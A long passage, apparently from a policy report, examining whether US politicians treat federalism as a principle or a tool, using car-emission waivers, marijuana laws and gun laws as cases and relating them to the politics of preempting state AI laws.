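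The equality objection also doesn't apply to AI. No federal law lets California regulate AI developers while forbidding Ohio to, so an attorney general who opposed the waiver only because it treats states unequally couldn't oppose California's SB 53 on the same grounds.

### The same states and the Clean Power Plan

In August 2015 Obama's EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants. Each state was to write a plan for meeting its target or have the federal government impose one. Twenty-seven states sued, and the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016 before it could take effect. The states argued, among other things, that the choice of how to generate electricity had always belonged to them, and that the EPA was violating the anti-commandeering rule by in effect conscripting their officials to carry out federal energy policy.

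All seventeen states in *Ohio v. EPA* had also fought the Clean Power Plan. Several attorneys general held office through both cases, including Patrick Morrisey of West Virginia, Ken Paxton of Texas and Alan Wilson of South Carolina. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for West Virginia in the Clean Power Plan case because Congress had not clearly given the EPA so much power. Less than four months later, West Virginia and its allies filed the brief against California's waiver.

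A single principle might justify both positions. Power plants stay where they are and states have long regulated their owners, while cars cross state lines and manufacturers gain from building one version for everybody. Someone could sincerely want states to govern power plants and Congress to govern cars. The EPA's 2007 argument would not justify both positions, however. If greenhouse gases need a national answer because they do the same harm wherever they come from, that applies to power plants too, and these states had rejected a national answer there. A simpler explanation is that the states were following their policy preferences, since both positions meant looser limits on carbon dioxide.

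Most Democratic-led states that took part held the opposite positions. They wanted the federal government to make Ohio clean up its power plants and to let California set its own car emission rules. Both positions fit their principle that federal law should set a floor. Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, still argues that federal emission rules should be "a baseline" and never a ceiling, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

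Preferring floors is a consistent position, but it reveals little about motive because anyone who wants strict rules would prefer them. SoRelle and Walker (2017), in *Both Democrats and Republicans care about 'states' rights'*, found the same division across many subjects, with Democrats in Congress leaning toward floors and Republicans toward ceilings. They concluded that neither party has a principled position on preemption.

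### Congress steps in, 2025

Until 2025, each president could reverse the last one's decisions about California. Republicans in Congress then tried to end the cycle. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three waivers granted by the Biden administration as "rules" and sent them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. Senate Republicans voted to go ahead even though the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on the act, had found that waivers are not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian had agreed.

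The most important of the three covered a California requirement that electric vehicles make up 35 percent of new car sales in 2026 and all of them by 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The Senate voted 51 to 44 on May 22 to cancel it. Every Republican who voted was in favor, as was one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. The House vote, 246 to 164, was less partisan, with 35 Democrats in favor, including two from California.

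Slotkin's vote put Michigan's carmakers ahead of California's authority, as Cox's testimony had seventeen years earlier, though she is a Democrat and he is a Republican. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the resolution canceling his own state's rule on pollution from heavy trucks and is now the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. He has been willing to override California on both truck pollution and AI.

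Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025. Canceling a waiver this way goes further than withdrawing it, because the EPA may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law. *Agonistic Federalism*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that since 2025 political coalitions have been fighting for the power to decide as well as for particular policies. The repeal fits that description, but people who cared only about the policy might also have chosen it if they expected to lose the next election.

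California's car rules depend on a federal agency's permission, which Congress can cancel. Congress could not use this shortcut against state AI laws, because they need no such permission.

### Where the courts stand

California and ten other states sued over the repeal on the day Trump signed it, arguing that it violated the separation of powers and principles of federalism. The judge refused Texas's request to join the case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reported that at a February 2026 hearing the judge, Haywood Gilliam, suggested that California's legal theory was untested but that there had been "some irregularity" in how Congress acted. The case was still pending in early November.

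A second case began in June 2026, when the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009. Judge Howell blocked the move on September 2 and ordered the agency to withdraw or correct its new classification. The administration appealed. On November 4, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling, arguing that she had usurped Congress's control over its own procedures (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The Senate had meanwhile effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers this year. A win on appeal may therefore come too late, since a Democratic Congress is unlikely to cancel the waivers.

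*Ohio v. EPA* is still pending. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that fuel producers, who had brought a related challenge, had standing to sue. The D.C. Circuit has since put the case on hold at the parties' request while the EPA decides what to do about the 2022 waiver.

### What changed and what did not

Neither party changed sides when the presidency changed hands. On the whole, Democrats and Republicans each backed whichever level of government was more likely to produce the emissions rule they wanted. The best tests of whether policy goals or control of the presidency drove their positions are 2008 and 2022. In 2008, Republican governors who wanted strict rules opposed a Republican president. In 2022, Republican attorneys general who wanted loose rules tried to shrink state power under a Democratic president.

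But Republican support for California did shrink. In 2008 Utah and Florida, both with Republican governors, were among the states committed to adopting California's rules, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Governor Douglas Testifies in Support of GHG Emissions Standards*. By 2020 Utah was in court against the waiver. It had a different governor and attorney general by then, so these were not the same officials abandoning a principle. As climate policy became more partisan, fewer Republicans wanted California's rules, and the party's support for California's right to set them faded too.

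Some Utah legislators say they would now defend that right. Ken Ivory, a Republican who leads the state's Federalism Commission, recalled telling the House speaker after the 2024 election that Utah would have to back California's governor whenever he acted within a state's proper powers, even on policies Utah Republicans disliked. The speaker agreed, according to States Newsroom's *Democrats, Republicans alike focus on states' rights as a way out*. Jennifer Dailey-Provost, a Democrat on the same commission, said getting Utah to say so publicly had been politically hard.

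The reversal is between power plants and cars. Republican-led states that invoked state authority over power plants opposed it over cars, and most Democratic-led states did the opposite. Both could do this for years without changing their minds about carbon dioxide, and few officials in either party defended a state's right to make a rule they disliked.

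## Why did state marijuana laws survive changes of president?

In 2004 Alabama's Republican attorney general, Troy King, asked the Supreme Court to let Californians grow marijuana for medical use. Alabama was defending California's right to make a rule that Alabama disliked. In Alabama, a third conviction for possessing the drug could lead to life in prison, according to The Washington Times (2004).

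Federal law still bans most marijuana. Congress put it in Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. California's voters allowed medical use anyway in 1996. About 40 states now do the same, and about half of all states let adults buy marijuana without a medical reason. State legalization has lasted through five changes of party in the White House.

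State and federal law can conflict this openly because the federal government may punish people who grow marijuana but, under the anti-commandeering rule, may not order states to punish them. The 1970 act also displaces state drug laws only where the two are in "positive conflict". A state that stops prosecuting marijuana users leaves enforcement to the federal government but does not make anyone break federal law.

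### *Gonzales v. Raich*

In August 2002, county deputies and federal drug agents came to Diane Monson's home in California. The deputies concluded that her six marijuana plants were legal under state law, but after a three-hour standoff, the federal agents destroyed the plants. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, sued. They argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover marijuana that nobody sold and that never left California.

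The Supreme Court ruled against them, 6 to 3, in June 2005. Justice John Paul Stevens relied on a 1942 case about a farmer who grew wheat for his own use. Congress could limit that wheat, though one farmer's crop hardly mattered, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. Stevens thought Congress could reasonably believe the same about homegrown marijuana.

The same nine justices had decided a similar case in 1995, when they struck down a federal ban on guns near schools by 5 to 4. The four liberal justices voted for federal power in both cases, although in the marijuana case that meant ruling against sick patients. Stevens said in a speech that August that he agreed with California's voters about the policy. Three conservatives, William Rehnquist, Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas, voted to limit federal power both times. O'Connor wrote in her dissent that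 if she were a Californian she "would not have voted for the medical marijuana ballot initiative" but that the state should be free to try it. Only Anthony Kennedy and Antonin Scalia voted against federal power over guns and for it over marijuana. Scalia explained that homegrown marijuana is "never more than an instant from the interstate market."

Seven of the nine judges therefore kept their position when it stopped producing results that their side usually liked. Judges can do this more easily than politicians because they hold office for life.

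Louisiana and Mississippi joined Alabama's brief. According to the Sacramento Bee's *Unlikely Allies Back State On Medical Pot* (2004), the brief called California's law "profoundly misguided" but denied that Congress could punish "purely local possession" for medical use. California, Maryland and Washington filed their own brief for the patients, but they had medical marijuana laws to protect. The three southern states opposed a Republican administration in support of a policy that Alabama, at least, thought was wrong, so neither party loyalty nor their views on drug policy explain their position.

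Principle and institutional interest could both explain why Alabama supported California's marijuana patients. Kevin Newsom, Alabama's solicitor general, said that on drug policy "the Californians are wrong, and the feds are right," according to the Media Awareness Project's *State Goes to Bat for Pot*, but that Alabama's long-term interest lay in keeping Congress within its proper limits. That autumn Alabama was also making a states' rights argument in the Supreme Court for executing people who had killed before they turned 18. It may have expected a ruling for California to be useful later, and it had little to lose by supporting patients on the other side of the country.

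Some people took the federal side for similar reasons. Community Rights Counsel, an environmental group, supported the Bush administration because it feared that a win for the patients would weaken federal environmental laws, according to the ABA Journal's *Flip Sides*. Douglas Kmiec, who wrote a brief for the patients on behalf of the Cato Institute, told the magazine that for too many people federalism had been "a doctrine of convenience." Cato has kept its position, and in November 2025 it asked the Supreme Court to hear a case that could overturn *Raich* (Berry, Skorup and Xenos, 2025, *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*). But libertarians usually oppose drug prohibition as well, so Cato's consistency is weaker evidence of principle than Alabama's brief.

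### When conservative states wanted federal law to win

Colorado's voters legalized marijuana for all adults in 2012, and shops opened in January 2014. That December, Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to strike down Colorado's system. They argued that the federal marijuana ban overrode it, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Permission For Lawsuit Seeking to Invalidate Colorado's Legalization*. They also complained that marijuana from Colorado was crossing their borders and burdening their police.

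According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did the Supreme Court deny a challenge to Colorado's pot laws?*, the Obama administration's top Supreme Court lawyer advised the justices not to take the case. The Court declined to hear it in March 2016 without giving a reason. Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, arguing only that the Court should have heard the complaint.

Nebraska and Oklahoma were also suing the EPA over the Clean Power Plan, arguing that the federal government was overriding state authority. Several Republican legislators in Oklahoma asked the state's attorney general, Scott Pruitt, to drop the marijuana case for that reason. Pruitt could have answered that Alabama had defended plants in a patient's own garden, while Colorado had licensed an industry whose product reached neighboring states, a distinction that a supporter of state power could accept.

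The remedy would probably have struck down Colorado's licensing rules, but no court could have made the state prohibit marijuana again. The drug would have stayed legal under state law with less regulation, which would have done little to keep it out of Nebraska.

### The memo, and the senator who defended it

In August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memo on how to treat states that had legalized marijuana. He listed eight federal priorities, including keeping the drug away from minors, gangs and states where it was illegal. Beyond those, he expected to leave enforcement to the states if they regulated the market well. No court could enforce the memo, and any later attorney general could withdraw it, as Jeff Sessions, Trump's first attorney general, did on January 4, 2018.

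Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado, said Sessions had assured him before being confirmed that this would not happen. Gardner blocked Justice Department nominees until April, when Trump promised to support a law leaving the matter to the states. Gardner and Elizabeth Warren then introduced a bill to exempt people who followed their state's marijuana laws from the federal ban, but it did not pass.

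Gardner presented this as a fight for states' rights, but his earlier votes suggest that this was not the whole explanation. As a House member, he voted in 2012 and 2014 against amendments that would have barred the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana programs (Taylor 2014, *Republican and 10th Amendment Task Force Votes on Rohrabacher-Farr Medical Marijuana Amendment*), although Colorado had allowed medical use since 2000. He represented a largely rural district then, but as a senator he answered to the whole state, which by 2018 had a large legal marijuana industry. He may also have changed his mind.

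Sessions's decision had little practical effect. His successor, William Barr, told senators in January 2019 that he would not go after companies that had relied on the 2013 memo. Under Biden, the Justice Department did not replace the memo, and state markets kept growing.

### The spending rider

Congress provides the more formal protection through a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill. Since December 2014, the rider has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the department therefore could not prosecute people who fully complied with those laws. The rider does not legalize marijuana or cover recreational sales.

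In 2003, Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, and Maurice Hinchey, a New York Democrat, began offering amendments to bar the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. The House rejected the amendments repeatedly before passing one in May 2014.

| Year | President | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | House vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Bush | 15 | 136 | Failed, 152–273 |
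| 2007 | Bush | 15 | 150 | Failed, 165–262 |
| 2012 | Obama | 28 | 134 | Failed, 163–262 |
| 2014 | Obama | 49 | 170 | Passed, 219–189 |
| 2015 | Obama | 67 | 175 | Passed, 242–186 |

(An independent cast the extra vote in 2003. The party counts for 2012 are one short of the total.)

The Democratic votes are strong evidence against a simple party motive. About two-thirds of voting Democrats supported the medical marijuana rider under Bush, based on NORML's *Historic House Vote* (2003) and Borden's *Detailed Compilation -- Stats and Voting Lists -- for Tonight's Hinchey Medical Marijuana Vote*. If they had mainly wanted to obstruct a Republican president, their support should have fallen once Obama took office. Instead, it rose to 72 percent in 2012, even though federal agencies had stepped up action against medical suppliers over the previous year, according to the Marijuana Policy Project's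 *U.S. House Democrats Support Ending Federal Interference in Medical Marijuana States*. In 2014 it reached 91 percent, based on the roll call in ProPublica's *House Vote 258*.

State marijuana laws probably survived because Democrats had changed their minds about marijuana. In 1998, House Democrats voted 103 to 86 for a resolution against legalizing it as medicine, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 435*. Sam Farr, a California Democrat who sponsored the rider, wrote in The Hill's *Trampling States' Rights* that it was "ultimately about protecting states rights," but he also called medical marijuana a matter of health care and compassion.

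Republican support is harder to interpret because it grew only under a Democratic president. That is consistent with a party motive, but opinion about marijuana was changing among Republicans too. In 2015 Tom McClintock, a California Republican, offered a second amendment that would have extended the medical rider's protection to recreational markets. Only 45 Republicans voted for it, compared with 67 for the medical rider, according to The Washington Times (2015), and it failed by 206 to 222. At least 22 Republicans therefore supported a state's right to allow medical marijuana but not recreational sales, so the policy mattered to them as well as the level of government.

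Taylor, who worked for the Drug Policy Alliance, a group that campaigns against drug prohibition, also looked at the House's 10th Amendment Task Force, whose members had organized to defend state power. Of the 44 members who voted in 2014, ten (23 percent) supported the rider, compared with 22 percent of all House Republicans, so joining the task force made almost no difference. Marsha Blackburn, a member who later fought the AI moratorium, voted no, while Ron DeSantis, who was not a member, voted yes.

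Party may have mattered more in 2019, when the House voted again on protecting recreational markets and fewer Republicans supported the amendment than in 2015. Marijuana Moment, a cannabis policy news site, suggested that some Republicans reacted to the lead sponsor now being a Democrat. It also noted that the House had fewer Republicans by then and that the new version covered more than the states.

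### Rescheduling under Trump

On December 18, 2025, a week after ordering the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, Trump signed an order to make medical marijuana research easier. On April 23, the Justice Department (2026) moved some marijuana to Schedule III, which allows medical use under federal controls. The change covers products approved by the Food and Drug Administration and marijuana that a state has licensed for medical use, so the drug's federal status now depends partly on a state's decision.

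State-licensed businesses must still register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which has given the federal government a new way to control them. By late October the agency had begun approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Those approvals covered seven states, and the agency had rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*). On November 23 a Pennsylvania company filed the third lawsuit against the agency's conditions (Angell 2026, *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling*).

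Gillian Schauer, who heads an association of state cannabis regulators, had warned in September about the lack of coordination. In *DEA Should Coordinate With State Officials*, Schauer (2026) wrote that the federal plan relied heavily on state regulatory systems and that states needed guidance before they could adapt their rules.

Recreational marijuana remains in Schedule I. The Biden administration proposed in 2024 to move all marijuana to Schedule III but did not finish the process. The Trump administration held new hearings on the idea in 2026, and the DEA filed its final brief in early November, according to *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (Angell, 2026).

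### Why the arrangement held

State marijuana laws survived largely because of the anti-commandeering rule, which bars the federal government from ordering states to enforce federal law. State and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests in the United States. Alabama alone made about 10,000 a year for possession at the time of *Raich*, while the DEA has about 5,000 agents for all drugs and all the countries it works in. Once a state's police stopped enforcing a ban, no president had enough federal agents to replace them. This protection rests on a principle of federalism, but it doesn't depend on what politicians believe because judges apply it. It also protects only states that decline to prohibit something, whereas state AI laws mostly impose duties.

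Closing thousands of marijuana shops would have been expensive and would have taken prosecutors away from other crimes. Rohrabacher argued in 2015 that federal authorities with little money should pursue terrorists instead, an argument people could accept without having a view on state authority.

Members from states with legal markets helped less than one might expect. Taylor lists eight Republicans from Colorado and Washington, the first states to legalize recreational use, who voted on the rider in 2014, and two of them supported it. As late as 2020, 17 Republicans from states with legal recreational marijuana voted against protecting those markets, according to Marijuana Moment. A few determined members, such as Rohrabacher, Farr and Gardner, mattered more. All three represented places that had already legalized some use, so they could defend the states and their own constituents at once.

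Public support probably mattered most in the long run, and it has little to do with principle. In a 2022 Pew survey, 88 percent of American adults thought marijuana should be legal for medical or recreational use. Legalization has also spread to states that once resisted it. Weed for Warriors Project (2025), a veterans' group, told the Supreme Court that Mississippi, which signed Alabama's brief in 2004, had become the 37th state to allow medical marijuana. Alabama has also legalized medical use, as did Oklahoma in 2018 and Nebraska in 2024. Officials in those states who called for a federal crackdown would now be targeting their own voters' programs.

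The rider is hard to remove, even though it expires with each spending law and Congress must renew it. It sits inside bills that Congress has to pass to keep the government open, and a president cannot veto one provision and sign the rest. Once the rider was in the previous year's law, its opponents had to persuade Congress to drop it, as Sessions tried to do in 2017.

Members who cared about patients, budgets or state power could also vote for the rider without approving of marijuana. It did not need many votes from members concerned with state power. If all ten supporters from the 10th Amendment Task Force had voted no in 2014, the rider would still have passed, 209 to 199.

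## Why does each party want state power over some gun laws and federal power over others?

In 2017 Texas passed a law requiring its cities and counties to cooperate with federal immigration agents. In 2021 it barred its state agencies from helping enforce new federal gun controls. California, by contrast, limits the help its police may give immigration agents, and its leaders have long asked Congress for stricter national gun laws.

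Each party supports state power over some gun laws and federal power over others, whereas on emissions the parties' inconsistency appeared only when one compared cars with power plants. Republicans have wanted states to be free not to help enforce federal gun laws, but have also wanted Congress to override strict state laws. Democrats have defended those strict laws against Congress, but have also asked Congress for national rules that would bind states with lax laws.

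### The sheriffs' case

The Brady Act, which President Clinton signed in 1993, required background checks on people buying handguns from dealers. The national system for running the checks would take about five years to build, so in the meantime Congress gave the work to local police chiefs and sheriffs. They had five business days to make a reasonable effort to find out whether a buyer could legally own a gun. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued, objecting to Congress making local officers carry out a federal program.

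The Supreme Court agreed with them in *Printz v. United States* (1997), one of the rulings that established the anti-commandeering rule. The five conservative justices outvoted the four liberals, as they had in the 1995 case about guns near schools. Justice Scalia called such commands "fundamentally incompatible with our constitutional system of dual sovereignty," according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, the Supreme Court reinforces the 10th Amendment* (2023). Justice Stevens, dissenting, worried that Congress might need state officials in an emergency, for instance to inoculate children against an epidemic.

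The ruling had little effect on gun sales. Sheriffs could still run the checks voluntarily, and the national system replaced them in November 1998.

Twenty years later, cities led by Democrats used the same anti-commandeering rule against a Republican president. Sanctuary cities limit how much their police and other employees help federal immigration agents. Trump's first administration tried to make them cooperate, and Gulasekaram, Su and Villazor found in *Anti-Sanctuary and Immigration Localism* that the cities had mostly won by relying on the rule. In June 2020 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's case against California's sanctuary laws, which left most of them in force, according to the Hoover Institution. Somin (2019) argued in *Making Federalism Great Again* that the administration had unintentionally strengthened the courts' protection of state autonomy.

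The second Trump administration has mostly lost in court over sanctuary policies too. In July 2025 a judge dismissed its suit against Illinois and Chicago (Bloomberg Government, *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy*, 2025). In August 2026 another judge dismissed its suit against a Michigan county (Michigan Public, *Federal judge dismisses Trump admin lawsuit against Washtenaw County "sanctuary" policies*, 2026). *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (Somin, 2026) describes a ruling soon afterward that let New Jersey keep immigration officers out of nonpublic areas of state property. It also describes a rare win for the administration, which depended on the Constitution's protection of contracts.

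The New York City ruling of October 15, 2026 shows how far judges have extended the sheriffs' argument. The Justice Department said it was not asking the city to take part in immigration enforcement and only wanted to remove obstacles to its own agents. Somin (2026) reports in *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* that the judge called this "a backdoor around the Tenth Amendment." Without its laws, the city could no longer stop its employees from spending city time and money on federal immigration work.

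President Biden appointed the judges in the Chicago, Michigan and New York cases, so those rulings alone don't show that the rule restrains judges who dislike sanctuary cities. The appeals court decision that upheld most of California's laws in 2019 is better evidence, because a George W. Bush appointee, Milan Smith, wrote it. Justice Breyer is a good example from the other side, because he dissented in *Printz* but joined the part of the 2018 sports-betting ruling that applied the rule against Congress.

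### The gun makers' shield

Gun-rights supporters have also asked Congress to override the states. In the late 1990s, cities began suing gun makers to recover the costs of shootings. In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits in state and federal courts seeking to hold gun makers and dealers responsible for crimes committed with their products. The House passed it 283 to 144, with 59 Democrats in favor, and the Senate passed it 65 to 31.

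Jack Reed of Rhode Island, who two decades later would defend state AI laws, led the opposition in the Senate. States have traditionally decided who must pay for an injury, and the act took much of that power away from their courts. Yet its drafters said one of its purposes was to protect "important principles of federalism, State sovereignty and comity between sister States." They reasoned that a court in one state could otherwise use a large damages award to set policy for gun companies everywhere. Supporters of AI preemption now make much the same complaint about California and New York.

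One exception to the act allows suits against companies that knowingly broke a state or federal law on selling or marketing guns. In 2021 New York passed a law written to fit that exception, requiring gun companies to take reasonable precautions against illegal sales and use. Other Democratic-led states passed similar laws, and a federal appeals court upheld New York's in July 2025. The scope of an AI preemption law might likewise depend on how states used its exceptions.

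But the act has lasted more than twenty years. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2009–10 and again in 2021–22, and Biden asked for its repeal, but Congress did not repeal it, partly because doing so would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. The same requirement helps defenders of state AI laws block preemption, but it would also make preemption hard to undo, so the states could lose their authority for decades if the coalition failed once.

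### The concealed-carry bill

More than half of states no longer require a permit to carry a concealed handgun in public, while others require training and a background check first. The Constitutional Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act, H.R. 38, would let anyone who may legally carry a concealed gun in one state do so in any other state that lets its own residents carry. Since a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, that means every state. New York would therefore have to accept an armed visitor who had never applied for a permit anywhere.

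Congress has voted on versions of this idea under presidents of both parties:

| Vote | President | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2009 | Obama | 38 | 20 | 58–39, short of the 60 needed |
| House, 2011 | Obama | 229 | 43 | Passed, 272–154 |
| Senate, 2013 | Obama | 44 | 13 | 57–43, short of the 60 needed |
| House, 2017 | Trump | 225 | 6 | Passed, 231–198 |

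The 2009 vote is the best evidence about Republicans' motives. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers, so a purely partisan Republican should have wanted to keep power in the states. All but two Republican senators who voted supported a federal rule anyway. Only seven House Republicans voted no in 2011, among them Justin Amash of Michigan, who thought Congress was exceeding its constitutional powers. Fourteen voted no in 2017, several of them from Northeastern states with strict gun laws. Marsha Blackburn, then a House member, voted yes.

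Democrats opposed the 2017 bill with an argument that a conservative might have made about health care. They said that each state should decide who could carry a concealed gun on its streets, and that the bill would impose the loosest state's standards on the rest. A group of Democratic attorneys general, led by New York's Eric Schneiderman, told Congress that the bill would override state and local decisions about public safety. Democrats have not usually objected to strict national gun rules, such as background checks. As with car emissions, they could defend both positions by saying that federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed.

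Republicans have a principled answer too. They regard carrying a gun as a constitutional right, and protecting constitutional rights from the states is an accepted use of federal power. Many of them compare the bill to states honoring each other's driver's licenses, although states do that by agreement and not because Congress requires it.

The 2017 bill never came to a vote in the Senate. The current one cleared the House Judiciary Committee by 18 to 9 in March 2025, according to Gun Carrier's *H.R. 38 Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act*. It had 189 sponsors by that November, and Bearing Arms' *End to Shutdown Would Open Door for Vote on Concealed Carry Reciprocity* (2025) suggested that a House vote might follow once the government shutdown ended. The bill was still pending on May 13, 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendars for May 13, 2026* (2026). Two days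 later, a member introduced a narrower version for certain members of the armed forces, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8855*. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they become law first, and the new Democratic majorities are unlikely to revive either one.

Gun Carrier, a trade site, also reports that 24 state attorneys general urged the House to pass H.R. 38 in May 2025. That month, about fifteen Republican attorneys general signed the letter asking Congress not to override state AI laws. Republicans held fewer than 30 of the 50 offices, so unless Democrats signed the gun letter, roughly ten or more Republicans must have signed both. They may have thought that gun owners have a constitutional right at stake and AI companies do not. Neither a general commitment to state authority nor a wish to protect the powers of their own offices can explain why they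 signed both letters.

### Gun sanctuaries

Around 2013, some conservative counties began borrowing the idea of the sanctuary city. A Second Amendment sanctuary is a state, county or town that has declared it will not help enforce gun laws it considers unconstitutional. Some declarations only express disapproval, while others promise that local officers won't enforce certain laws. Many sanctuary counties have kept enforcing the laws they objected to. By 2020, one count had found more than 950 sanctuary counties, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Sanctuary and Local Government Law* (2020).

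The anti-commandeering rule protects states and their local governments only from the federal government, so a county can't use it against its own state. In most of the country, a county has only the powers its state gives it. A sheriff who refuses to enforce a state gun law therefore cannot rely on *Printz*. Even so, Mack, one of the two sheriffs who won that case, later founded the main organization of sheriffs who claim the right to refuse. Tice (2025), in *Outside the Second Amendment*, reports that 43 states bar local governments from making their own gun rules, often on the ground that gun laws should be uniform. Gun-rights supporters have thus favored federal power over permits, state power over cities, and county power over enforcement, and each choice loosens gun rules.

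Missouri went furthest with its Second Amendment Preservation Act of 2021, which declared certain federal gun laws "invalid to this state." The act barred officials from enforcing those laws and let "any person" sue a police agency that did, according to Michigan Public (2023). Biden's Justice Department sued, and a federal district judge struck the act down. In August 2024 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld that ruling. Judge Steven Colloton (2024), another George W. Bush appointee, wrote that Missouri could refuse to help federal agents, but under the Supremacy Clause it could not claim to cancel federal law. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2025, according to Bearing Arms' *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Revive Missouri's 'Second Amendment Preservation Act'* (2025).

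Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports both kinds of sanctuary, thought the court had decided the case wrongly but had shown other states how to write a law that would survive. He wrote in Reason that a state could refuse to help enforce the federal law without calling it invalid.

### What drove the movement

The best study of the county movement is Filindra, Reller and Burnett's *The Emergence of the Second Amendment Sanctuary Movement* (*Publius*, 2025). By their count, a third of all American counties had enacted sanctuary ordinances. They used data on which counties had done so to test two explanations. The first was partisan federalism, the idea that national partisan groups support sanctuary policies in friendly places to frustrate their opponents. The second was that, because views about guns are linked to racial identity, the ordinances appeared mainly in majority-white counties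 where the white population was shrinking. They found strong evidence for the partisan explanation and weak, inconsistent evidence for the racial one.

That result fits a party motive, but a policy motive could also explain it. Republican counties tend to have more residents who own guns and dislike gun control, so a Republican county might declare itself a sanctuary out of party loyalty or because its residents disliked the law. The concealed-carry votes suggest that the two motives have become harder to separate. Twenty Democratic senators voted for reciprocity in 2009, but only six House Democrats did in 2017.

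The timing of the state laws is also evidence about motive, because they closely tracked who was president. Several states passed laws in 2009 and 2010, after Obama took office, declaring that guns made and kept within their borders were exempt from federal regulation. Another wave came in 2013, when Obama proposed new gun controls. The largest came in 2021, after Biden's election, when at least a dozen states considered sanctuary bills, according to SPLC's *Popular Among Antigovernment Extremists, 'Second Amendment Sanctuary' Resolutions Pose Risks* (2021). The Texas law applies only to federal gun controls adopted on or after January 19, 2021, the day before Biden's inauguration, so it left state agencies free to help enforce every earlier federal gun law, including those that Trump's first administration had enforced.

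The county movement grew fastest from 2018 to 2020, while Trump was president, so it did not follow the presidency in the same way. Many of those counties were reacting to their own state governments. In Virginia, Democrats won the legislature in 2019 and passed several gun laws the next spring. By June 2020, 91 of the state's 95 counties had declared themselves sanctuaries, according to *What the Second Amendment Sanctuary Movement Says About the Upcoming Election* (2020), published in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*. Conservatives were resisting whichever government Democrats controlled, but those governments were also the most likely to pass gun laws.

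### Why the rule has outlasted its users' opinions

Supporters of immigration sanctuaries tend to oppose gun sanctuaries, and vice versa, though the constitutional questions are nearly the same. In Reason, Somin calls this "fair weather federalism." Yet the anti-commandeering rule has grown stronger since 1997. Sheriffs used it against Clinton's background checks, cities used it against Trump, and conservative states wrote it into their gun laws under Biden. Each side has had reason to defend the rule in court, even if few of the people involved would have defended the other side's use of it.

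Both parties also need the *Printz* rule at the same time, because it applies to every subject. Texas's gun law matters little while Trump is president, but the state would need *Printz* if a Democratic president pushed new gun controls. If Republicans persuaded the Supreme Court to overturn the rule to defeat sanctuary cities, they would lose that protection. The stakes are large because states and localities employ about 90 percent of law enforcement personnel, according to the Cato Institute.

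In Congress, by contrast, the votes on the 2005 act and on concealed carry depended on whether enough members wanted looser gun rules. Concern for state authority changed very few votes, and the 2005 act took away most of the states' power over gun makers' liability. State AI laws depend much more on votes in Congress than on the anti-commandeering rule. For the politics of AI to work as the politics of that rule has, Republicans would need state AI laws of their own that they feared a Democratic federal government might override. Tennessee, Utah and Arkansas already have AI laws.

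## Do politicians and voters in general treat federalism as a tool?

Congress and the states both make law on many subjects besides cars, marijuana and guns. Those three are unusually heated, so politicians may have been less consistent about state power there than on food labels or trucking. Political scientists have looked for the same behavior more widely by counting laws and polling voters. They mostly agree that politicians treat state power as a tool, but they disagree about voters. The disagreement matters for the AI coalition because a senator who stops defending the states will lose votes over it only if voters care which level of government decides.

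### What Congress has preempted

SoRelle and Walker collected the federal laws enacted from 1990 to 2012 that preempted state power in some way, and concluded that neither party has a principled position on preemption. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush each signed 64 of these laws in eight years, and roughly the same number passed in an average year whichever party held the House. The share of federal laws that preempted state or local power rose from about 3.5 percent in the 1990s to about 6 percent from 2000 to 2009.

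If Republicans had been defending the states on principle, they should have preempted less than Democrats did. The similar amount of preemption under Clinton and Bush is weaker evidence than it looks, because Republicans held the House for six of each president's eight years, so the same party was writing the bills for most of both presidencies. Comparing Democratic and Republican Houses avoids that problem.

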